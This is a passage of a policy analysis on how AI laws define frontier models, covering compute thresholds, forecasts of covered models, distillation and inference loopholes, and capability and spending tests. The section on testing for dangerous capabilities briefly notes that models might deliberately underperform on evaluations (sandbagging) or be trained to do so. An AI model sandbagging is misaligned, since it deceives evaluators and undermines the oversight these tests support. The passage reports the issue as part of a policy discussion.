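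Another approach is to look at the chips a company controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity available to five of the largest developers for research, training and serving customers. Chip counts can show that a small company could not have trained a frontier model, but they are less useful for large companies, all of which could have. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts xAI's Colossus 2 data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At half speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half, but its size doesn't show how much of that capacity went into one model.

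The developer tests raise similar problems. Listed companies publish their revenue, but many AI laboratories are private, and none has had to report AI spending as the FRONTIER Act defines it. Epoch AI keeps a public database of revenue, funding and computing capacity at frontier developers. This would probably be enough to identify the obvious cases, but companies near a limit would be harder to classify.

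The official records, meaning the Illinois filings and the FRONTIER Act's registry, would not show whether a company that stayed off the list was right to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to confirm that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. Existing regimes also cannot detect whether a developer avoided a threshold by using distillation or splitting its training.

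### How many models cross each threshold

Epoch AI's last itemised count, from mid-2025, lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be. The 33 came from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, released shortly afterwards, became the third.

Two forecasts from that spring projected how these numbers would grow. The first, published in April 2025, used Epoch's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023. Its researchers modelled several ways future releases might be spread across levels of training compute, then counted how many would exceed each threshold through 2028.

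Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training. It then estimated how much smaller other models' training runs would be, based on the pattern since 2010 and adjusted for the number of models expected near the top. The middle scenario assumed that the largest run would grow 4.6-fold each year and the number of notable models by 18 percent.

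| | Above 10^23 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's counts, mid-2025 | At least 324 | 33, and 22 uncertain | 3, including Grok 4 |
| Epoch's projection, start of 2027 | | | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| April 2025 forecast, end of 2028 | | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch's projection, 2030 | | | 235 (61 to 528) |

The ranges for Epoch's projections come from its conservative and aggressive scenarios, while the ranges in the April forecast are 90 percent confidence intervals. The two forecasts agree fairly well. If the number in Epoch's middle scenario grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028.

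Epoch AI expected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and 30 by 2027, but public estimates still identify only a handful. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the model with the largest known training run.

Secrecy explains part of the shortfall, since a model cannot be counted without an estimate of its training compute. Developers may also have trained fewer very large models than the forecasters expected. Transformer reports that the big companies put much of their computing power into experiments that made training more efficient. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said a company wants to be confident in its algorithms before committing to a long, expensive training run. Rivals also had little reason to rush after Grok 4, because evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Without figures for the closed models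 of 2026, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the shortfall each explanation accounts for. If David Sacks is right that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, secrecy explains more of it.

Neither forecast gives the number of regulated products. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything its developer builds from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 are a single entry, though a developer in California might need a separate transparency report for each. Epoch also limits its projections to notable models, which included only 156 of the 324 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A forecast of the EU's ordinary tier from the same data would therefore be much too low.

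The number of regulated companies grows more slowly than the number of models. A developer with ten frontier models needs only one safety framework, and the size tests keep some developers out of the stricter tiers.

### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. A fixed threshold therefore falls further behind the largest model every year. The table below starts from Grok 4 and assumes the trend continues.

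| | Largest training run | 10^26 as a share of the largest run | A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 × 10^26 | 20% | 5 × 10^25 |
| After one year | 2.5 × 10^27 | 4% | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| After two years | 1.3 × 10^28 | 0.8% | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| After three years | 6.3 × 10^28 | 0.16% | 6.3 × 10^27 |

At the start, the American laws apply only to developers who train a model at least a fifth as large as the biggest in the world. Three years later, a model 1/600 the size of the biggest is enough. Few developers train models close to the largest size and many train smaller ones, so each drop in this fraction brings in more models than the one before. The number of models released each year is also rising. In the April 2025 forecast, the number of models added above 10^25 and 10^26 therefore grows each year.

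A relative threshold rises with the largest training run, so the number of new models above it depends mainly on how many developers keep up with the leader. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run to date, the April forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's middle scenario has 11 models above such a threshold in 2030. If a model stayed covered after the threshold rose past it, the total would grow by a similar number each year.

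A relative threshold can be broader than a fixed one. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10^25, half the fixed American figure. On Epoch's estimates, it would cover GPT-5, which the American threshold misses, but not Llama 3.1 405B.

It is also harder to use, like any definition based on rank. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 could be wrong by a factor of 30, and one company could exempt its rivals from the law by training a model ten times larger.

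A threshold in dollars falls between the two. According to Epoch AI, the amount of computing a dollar buys has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, so the compute needed to reach New York's original $100 million floor would have risen at roughly that rate without new legislation. But the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, so they would still have outgrown this floor by a factor of about 3.4 a year, compared with 5 for a fixed compute threshold.

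### Who can move the threshold

None of the laws sets its compute threshold relative to the largest model, so someone has to change the number by hand.

| | Who can change the compute threshold | Which way | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object | Up or down | When necessary, with no fixed date |
| SB 53 | The California legislature | Up or down | Whenever it passes a new statute; a state department makes recommendations every year |
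| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | At any time, with a review at least every two years; a change takes effect after at least 180 days |

The EU is the best equipped to deal with a threshold that has become too low, because its underlying test is already relative and providers can rebut the presumption. The Center for Data Innovation also notes that the Act, in giving the Commission power to amend the threshold, expressly mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as changes to consider.

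California's law sets a numerical threshold without any such test, and developers cannot ask for an exception. New York and Illinois wrote the same number into their own laws, so amending California's law would not change theirs.

The FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold suits this problem better than its other limits suggest, because the bill allows, but does not require, annual adjustments. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold each year, the Under Secretary would have to multiply the threshold by 25 at each two-year review to keep it at the same share of the largest run. The largest run would more than double again during the 180-day wait. Annual adjustments would be smaller and easier to plan for.

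The U.S. House of Representatives bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to keep the number of covered models steady, either. Under its criteria, a hundred models above 10^26 would be a reason to raise the threshold only if most of them were safe.

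## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

A compute threshold helps safety only if the models above it tend to be the dangerous ones. In 2024, while California debated its first frontier bill, researchers disagreed about whether that would be true. Models released since then have weakened the case for compute thresholds, but the proposed replacements also have serious problems.

### The case for a first filter

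*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) connects compute to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them for more purposes and will rely on them more heavily.

Each step has exceptions. Some models got worse at certain tasks as developers scaled them up, and ability can jump suddenly even when loss falls smoothly. The harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

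They preferred compute anyway for practical reasons. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. With a given training method, a company cannot cut compute without making the model worse. Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures, including parameter counts, user numbers and capability tests. Compute got only a medium rating for tracking risk, but it was the only measure they rated high on ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and outside verification.

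Because the measure is crude, they wanted it to trigger only further scrutiny. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Similarly, American environmental regulators check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they do a full risk assessment.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also defends compute as a stopgap. It concedes that laws restricting model releases need careful cost-benefit analysis and adjustable criteria, but argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

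### Hooker's objection

The best-known critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which Sara Hooker published in 2024 when she was head of the research group Cohere For AI. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so a fixed threshold would probably fail to reduce risk.

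Her employer, Cohere, sells language models and has a stake in where governments set thresholds, though a compute threshold may not hurt a company whose models fall below California's. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting operations.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited purpose of a threshold. They agreed with her that compute was a poor measure of risk and that any threshold would need updating, but disagreed about how quickly the measure would fail, expecting its link with risk to weaken gradually. They also predicted that improvements made after the main training run would not let a model "leapfrog" others that had used orders of magnitude more compute.

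### How the predictions held up

Until late 2024, training compute tracked general ability fairly well. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, observed that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores support this, since their average error was small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. But those estimates leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

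OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), many people had expected OpenAI's next frontier model to be a much larger version of GPT-4. Instead, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and o1 did much better than its rivals in mathematics and coding. A few months later, a smaller model, o3-mini, matched o1 in both.

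The small models were probably far below the American threshold. A Microsoft research paper estimated that o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, has about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the figure could be wrong. By the usual formula, a model that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, almost eleven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

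The California governor's panel named eight frontier models, but only Grok-3 had a training compute estimate above the American threshold of 10^26 operations in Epoch's mid-2025 count. Several of the others had no reliable estimate, but another, DeepSeek's R1, was built on a model trained with about 3 percent of that compute.

A new flagship model does not always need more compute than the last. By Epoch's central estimates, GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, though the errors in those estimates could be large enough that GPT-5 actually used more. Less direct evidence suggests that Mistral Large 4 used less compute than Mistral Large 2. To match Epoch's compute estimate for Large 2, Large 4 would have needed about 71 trillion training tokens, roughly twice the largest number used for any model in the Commission's examples.

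These cases count against the prediction about leapfrogging, at least in mathematics and coding. Heim and Koessler could answer that larger models can learn to reason too, so among developers using the same methods, the one with the most compute may still lead. But a statute with a fixed threshold also needs the capabilities of models trained with that much compute to stay roughly the same. If a new technique improves every model as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, the ranking stays the same, but a model trained with 10^25 operations can do what used to take 10^26. Heim and Koessler had suggested setting thresholds about an order of magnitude lower to allow for such improvements, but the American laws kept the 10^26 figure from 2023.

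### Doing more with less training

**Better algorithms.** Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall from the American threshold to the European one is:

years = log(10) ÷ log(*g*)

A twofold gain each year compounds to tenfold in 3.3 years, a threefold gain in 2.1 years, and a fivefold gain in 1.4 years. Any of these rates would make a threshold outdated within a few years of enactment. Heim and Koessler noted that only a few papers had tried to measure the real rate, and the result depends on which ability a researcher holds constant.

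Better algorithms also give a regulator reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Lowering it would keep equally dangerous models covered as they come to need less compute, but would also bring in start-ups and universities that can now train such models cheaply. Cheaper chips are only a reason to raise it, because they let more people afford a given model without making the model more dangerous. Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU's AI Act conflates algorithmic and hardware progress when it lists hardware efficiency among the reasons to change its thresholds.

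*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and related techniques can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. It cautions that the experiments behind its estimates were not designed to measure these savings.

A reasoning model usually does better when it uses more compute to answer a question, but training thresholds don't count that compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, extra compute per answer can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase, but only if the model uses 100,000 to a million times more of it. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown made a bolder claim in October 2024, likening the reasoning approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

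A model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in the compute it uses to think, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), because researchers need time to work out how to use that much well. Cost also limits everyday use more than it limits a determined attacker. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, using a thousand times more compute raises the price to $10, which is too much for a free chatbot but a small expense for someone planning a serious crime.

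This compute would be hard to count toward a legal threshold. The same model could exceed the threshold when a customer pays for long answers but not otherwise, and the developer would not know before release whether it would. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a second, lower threshold alongside the 10^26 one might help. That would catch more of the models that longer thinking can improve, but it would also cover many that nobody uses in that way.

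The shift also makes development harder to monitor. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when capability came mainly from large training runs, regulators could track the chips and electricity those runs required and roughly predict what the next model could do.

### Repairing the count

Pistillo and Villalobos treat these techniques as possible legal loopholes, along with fine-tuning and model expansion, in which a developer enlarges an existing model instead of training a bigger one from scratch. Most of their proposed fixes change how compute is counted. They would include fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, add the compute saved by expansion or distillation to a model's total, and take account of compute used to answer questions.

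The proposal for distilled models would make the biggest difference in Europe. In the earlier example, a large company used 6 × 10^24 operations to distil a small model from its flagship. If the law multiplied that figure by ten to account for the compute that distillation saved, the total would be 6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. Regulators would also need to know how a developer made its model, which is harder to check from outside than how many chips it used.

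California and the EU already count fine-tuning and other later training toward a model's compute, which now looks like the better choice. Heim and Koessler had advised lawmakers to count only the main training run, because later stages usually added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent, in the language models they knew of. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting industry estimates that these stages made up 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow.

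Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another open question, which is what counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. They also ask whether a new model is covered if its developer trains it below the threshold, using a more efficient design that a covered model helped discover. A legislature could answer either way, but states could easily give different answers, and the same model would then be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

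### Models just below the threshold

The argument for a high threshold is that the leading developers will find new dangers before smaller companies can reproduce them, but that lead lasts only until the smaller companies catch up.

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek described its own reasoning model, R1, in a paper and published the model's parameters. This is a single case, and copying a method is easier than matching a leader at everything. But four months is shorter than the year between California's reviews of its definitions, and after a review the legislature would still have to pass a new law to change them.

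Catching up matters more when the follower releases its model's weights. A company that sells access to a model can add safeguards or withdraw the model after discovering a danger, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those people can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the main training run. A law that exempts all models trained with less than 10^26 operations is therefore a poor fit for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and similar models. This is a problem even if nobody has shown that such a model is dangerous, because the laws do not require anyone to check.

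Compute is an even weaker guide to danger for specialised models. Heim and Koessler report that biological design tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. They doubt that any compute threshold would make sense for the most specialised of these tools. Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047 was therefore reasonable for biology. It had less evidence behind it for general-purpose models at the time, because OpenAI had released o1-mini only that month and R1 did not appear until the following January.

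### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Lawmakers could define covered models by their capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, to write a definition based on the capabilities these laws are meant to address and to update it as models improve. This definition would cover a distilled model that could help someone build a weapon while excluding a huge model that couldn't. It could also cover a protein-design tool if lawmakers dropped the requirement that a model be general.

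Capability tests can also miss dangerous models. A model may have an ability that a test fails to find, since small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A company could choose tests that are unlikely to reveal dangerous abilities, or train its model to do badly on them. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. An accurate result can go out of date if users later connect the model to better tools.

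Under a capability test, as under any definition based on danger, a developer could not know before training whether its model would be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a test would discourage developers from looking for dangers, since finding one would bring them under the law. A regulator could avoid this by running the tests itself, but it would need access to models from companies the law does not yet cover.

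Heim and Koessler propose using compute first and capability tests second. This works well when the threshold covers too many models, because testing can exempt the harmless ones, but a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested. To catch those models, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold and make the initial tests cheap, or give a regulator the power to bring individual models under the law, as the EU has done.

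A compromise called effective compute adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given performance, the compute used to train a model that way counts double. Some companies use effective compute to decide when to run safety tests. Heim and Koessler recommended against using it in regulation because researchers had not agreed on which performance to measure, and because outsiders would need a company's technical secrets to check the figure.

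### Ranking models and measuring companies

The table below compares the 10^26 threshold with two other tests. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule covers any company that spends over $1 billion a year developing advanced, general AI.

| Example | More than 10^26 operations | Within a year of the best | Developer spends over $1 billion a year |
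|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at the end of 2026 | Probably | No | Almost certainly |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at the end of 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek's R1, when released | No | Probably | Not publicly known |
| Small model that a large AI company distils from its flagship | No | If it scores well enough | Yes |
| Similar model distilled by a start-up | No | If it scores well enough | No |
| Laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and has no revenue | If its model is large enough | If its model is good enough | Yes |
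| ESM3 | No | No, because it is not general | Depends on the developer |
| Can the developer tell before training? | Yes | Roughly | Usually, from its budget |

A ranking test would have covered R1 despite its low compute, and it drops old models without anyone amending the law. Developers can also plan for it to some extent. If a company starts training in January and expects to release its model in September, that model will be compared with the best model of the previous September, whose scores are already public. The company still has to predict its own model's scores.

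A model does not become safer when its rivals improve, which is a problem for laws that cover models by rank. Suppose the best model in the world could help someone make a biological weapon. Two years later it can still do so, but a similar new model would rank too low to be covered. Ranking therefore suits rules meant to give early warning of new dangers better than rules meant to control known ones. Brundage and colleagues also use rank to set the depth of scrutiny. They recommend basic audits for frontier AI generally and more thorough ones for the companies closest to the state of the art.

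**Company spending.** Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover all of a company's activities, including its small models and those it uses only internally. It would also cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A company might fail to keep a powerful new algorithm secret, or run hundreds of small models together as a single system. It might also combine a capable model that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker one that knows a lot about them. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers would not cover all of this, because they apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

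They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. American law often regulates such businesses by size. Regulators instead approve drugs one at a time, because a manufacturer usually cannot make a pill more dangerous after shipping it.

A company usually knows its research budget, and the rule covers both last year's actual spending and this year's planned spending. But the definition of which research counts is vaguer than the dollar figure. It depends partly on whether a company is foreseeably aiming for reasoning comparable to a typical person's, and a company near the spending limit could dispute that it is. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with that as they do in banking and labour law. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so an attempt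 to do this would be easy to spot.

The rule's main weakness is that it misses dangerous models from companies that spend less. A company could train several models above the American threshold in a year and still be exempt. A start-up that distilled another company's flagship model would spend far less.

Lawmakers could combine the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a statute could apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and then regulate the company's risky activities generally. This would cover the smaller models of companies that have crossed the threshold, much as California's July 2025 bill would have done. A law that applied to developers meeting either the compute test or the spending test would cover more companies, but it would still miss a start-up with a cheap and dangerous model.

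Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this problem. If dangerous abilities spread to many cheap models, governments might consider strict limits on who can own or use them, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan would put more effort into making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

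## The case for the narrow term and the case for the broad one

Even with a perfect measure of capability, a legislature would still have to decide how many models to cover. It could cover only the few most capable models, as California did, or general-purpose models of every size, as the EU did. The choice depends on which harms the law is meant to address and how much it requires of developers.

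### New dangers and the companies that meet them first

The main argument for "frontier" is that severe dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, before anyone has prepared for them. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) bases the case for regulating frontier AI on the assumptions that these systems pose significant risks and that companies will not reduce those risks enough by regulating themselves.

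Anthropic's Claude Mythos supports the first assumption. Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026 because the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. CSIS reports that this led the Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. In June the administration chose a voluntary scheme instead.

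There is also evidence for the second. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Another group, SaferAI, rated the maturity of companies' risk management, and the highest score was 34 percent.

These findings justify covering frontier developers, but they are weaker grounds for exempting all other developers. The index graded only the biggest companies, and smaller ones may test even less. A danger that first appears in frontier models also remains after more advanced models replace them at the frontier.

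### Compliance costs

A narrow law also spares companies that can't afford to comply. The Center for Data Innovation calls an overly broad definition a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The Center doesn't estimate the size of this tax, and CSIS compares nine regulatory frameworks without estimating the cost of any of them.

Complying with the same safety rules can take a much larger share of a small company's revenue. As a rough example, suppose a developer needs ten specialists, each costing $300,000 a year, to write a safety framework, run the tests and deal with auditors. The total of $3 million is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, but 60 percent for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. If the law required only documentation from the start-up, and one specialist could produce it in a month, the cost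 would be $25,000, or 0.5 percent of its revenue.

The affordability argument therefore counts against heavy duties for small companies, but not against light duties. Its strength also depends on the market. In Arnold and Bernardo (2025), *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, two researchers at the Institute for Law and AI argue that lawmakers should worry more about stifling innovation where many start-ups are trying AI in risky fields such as health care than where a few large companies receive large, stable investments, as in frontier development.

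### What a small agency can do

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that so few companies build frontier systems that the government can follow their work without massively increasing its capacity. An agency with 20 examiners could assign four to each of five developers, but if it had to supervise 100 companies, each examiner would be responsible for five.

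But even five frontier developers are hard to supervise, because an examiner has to judge whether a company's tests would have found a dangerous ability, and the people best qualified to judge that often work for the companies. Arnold and Bernardo warn that state agencies may lack the knowledge to keep a definition up to date, which is a smaller task.

Light duties take less expertise to enforce. An official who doesn't know how to test a model for cyberattack skills can still check whether a company has published a summary of its training content. A small agency could plausibly enforce both a broad reporting rule and a narrow auditing rule, but an auditing rule that covered every developer would probably overwhelm it.

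### Leaving everyday harms to other laws

Supporters of a narrow law can treat discrimination and fraud as important and still leave them to other laws. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes frontier rules as a layer on top of laws for particular fields, such as housing and consumer protection, whose regulators already know those fields. The Center for Data Innovation points to Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions and to amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act. Sexton cites the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, whatever tool made them.

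Rules like these can cover a single-purpose hiring program, which is neither frontier nor general-purpose AI. They may also need revising less often. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), Aspen Digital's collection of AI definitions, notes that the arrival of ChatGPT led the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to revise its definition of an AI system. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that defines its scope by the decisions a system makes, needed no such revision.

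This argument's weakness is that it assumes the other laws exist and work. The Algorithmic Accountability Act never passed, and a job applicant in a state without rules like Colorado's may have to rely on older discrimination law. A criminal ban on distributing images does little for a victim who can't identify the distributor, and it doesn't require the maker of an image generator to stop the model from producing them.

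### Is a narrow bill easier to pass?

CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones became law. But this pattern is better evidence about duties than about scope. The final model test in SB 1047 was at least as narrow as the one in SB 53, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it was narrow.

The bills that passed afterwards require less of developers. None requires them to be able to shut a model down, and New York dropped its ban on releasing high-risk models. But Illinois passed mandatory audits almost unanimously, so legislators will sometimes accept a heavier duty when it applies only to a few rich companies.

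A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, has a wider scope. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent over $100 million on training models in the previous year. At the chip prices assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's upper threshold. The bill would therefore cover many small models from well-funded companies, but not a start-up's only model. CSIS thinks the legislature may still drop the cheaper models from the bill, as New York did.

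Supporters and critics of narrow laws disagree about whether those laws will later be broadened. California's legislators treated SB 53 as a first step, writing that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect" in which New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their bills towards SB 53 once it had passed. Illinois added a duty to California's approach but kept the same scope. The FRONTIER Act could make that scope the broadest allowed, since it would override some state laws and its thresholds could only rise.

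A narrow law might still improve safety practices at developers it doesn't cover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the leading companies' safety measures will become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. But most of those companies scored so low in 2025 that smaller developers could match them without doing much.

### Why include ordinary models?

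The arguments for a broad category are older than most of the frontier laws. In September 2022, the software industry group BSA opposed covering general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, saying this would defeat the purpose of a law built around well-defined, high-risk uses.

The following April, researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and other organisations published a reply, which more than 50 institutions and individuals joined. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* calls general-purpose AI "an expansive category" and argues that the law should apply across a range of technologies. The group wanted duties to start when the developer chooses the training data and design, according to Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023). It also argued that developers should not be able to escape liability with a standard disclaimer,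 according to NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*.

A developer's disclaimer of liability matters most when a small business builds on the developer's model. If the business's tool for screening job applications unfairly rejects women because of patterns in the training data, only the developer can retrain the model. But if the developer has disclaimed all liability, the applicants can pursue only the small business, which knows less about the cause than the developer does. A large bank could demand better information in its contract, but a small business usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

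Bias, scams and fake intimate images don't require a leading model. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* notes that general-purpose systems have reproduced biases against women and people of colour, and calls the exclusion of these systems from the EU's original proposal a loophole for some of the world's most powerful companies.

Legal clarity, as well as concern about everyday harms, was a reason to favour a broad category. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about extreme risks from AI, recommended in *AI Act Trilogues* (2023) that the Act treat foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI.

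A broad category does not guarantee protection against these harms, though. The EU's ordinary tier does not require developers to test for bias, and only developers in the upper tier must assess risks to fundamental rights. The business with the screening tool would get some useful information about the model's limits but still have to find the bias itself.

The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that rules should match the type of system and the harm, because a chatbot for children and an algorithm that sets prices need different treatment. This is a good argument for more than one law. But whether a law about developers should include ordinary models depends instead on how often the developer is the only one who can supply the information or fix the problem.

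### When last year's frontier becomes common

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models of the moment. But it warns against limiting AI governance to those models, since models behind the frontier may also be dangerous. As a dangerous capability spreads beyond the frontier, more people can get a model that has it.

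Whether the danger grows or shrinks as a capability spreads depends on how fast defences improve. A simple way to estimate it is:

successful attacks ≈ people with access × share who attempt one × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a hundred times as many people have access and the same share of them attempt an attack. If better defences cut each attempt's chance of success by 90 percent, successful attacks still rise tenfold. If they cut it by 99.9 percent, successful attacks fall to a tenth of the original number.

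The case for a narrow law is strongest for software. Sexton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their strongest cyber models so that selected organisations could fix vulnerabilities first. If those organisations use the time well, a widely available model with the same skill will find fewer vulnerabilities a year later. But hospitals and small firms often run old software that nobody updates. Biological threats have no equivalent of a software patch. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may remain dangerous for years after more capable models overtake it, because vaccines and better disease surveillance take a long time to develop.

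Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches have a limit. If millions of people could build such models, no agency could supervise every developer, so governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting against attacks.

### Objections to the word itself

Some critics reject the term "frontier AI" as well as the laws that use it. Before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Jack Stilgoe, a researcher who works on responsible AI, complained that the British government had let the industry set the agenda. He said OpenAI had coined the term and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary.

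The claim about the phrase's origin is probably wrong. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) found the phrase in a March 2018 *China Daily* report of a speech by China's science minister, and in 2019 papers on medicine and finance by Chinese researchers. There it meant little more than "new and promising".

The term "frontier AI" became associated with danger in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, who included a few OpenAI employees, published their definition in July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum later that month. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and explained the new name in almost the same words as a blog post by three people who had co-written the July paper. Companies helped give the term the meaning that lawmakers adopted, though they did not invent it.

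Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term "frontier AI". The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object to its metaphor in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), on the blog Schneier on Security. They argue that the American frontier gave settlers a "permission structure" for taking land and exploiting people, and that the word now does something similar for AI companies. Their examples include training on copyrighted work without permission and paying Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to review violent and sexual material. These practices would not count as catastrophic risks under the American laws.

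The more practical worry is that talk of the frontier distracts from present harms. An essay in Scientific American accuses AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Researchers have a similar dispute about the word "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against reserving it for catastrophes, and Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe growing pressure to include the ways AI reinforces systemic harms.

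The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends planning for future systems as long as the speculation stays within what people can reasonably understand from current AI and society. Planning for cyberattacks easily meets that condition after Mythos, but a law about machines that nobody knows how to build might not.

It is hard to show that attention to one kind of harm has crowded out the other. California and the EU regulate advanced models and everyday uses of AI, which suggests that a legislature can do both, though nobody knows what they would have done if the companies had emphasized something else. The companies' motives are also mixed. Frontier laws put duties on the companies that promoted the term, and OpenAI called for licensing powerful models in 2023. But those companies may prefer a safety framework to rules on copyright or pay, which could cost them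 more.

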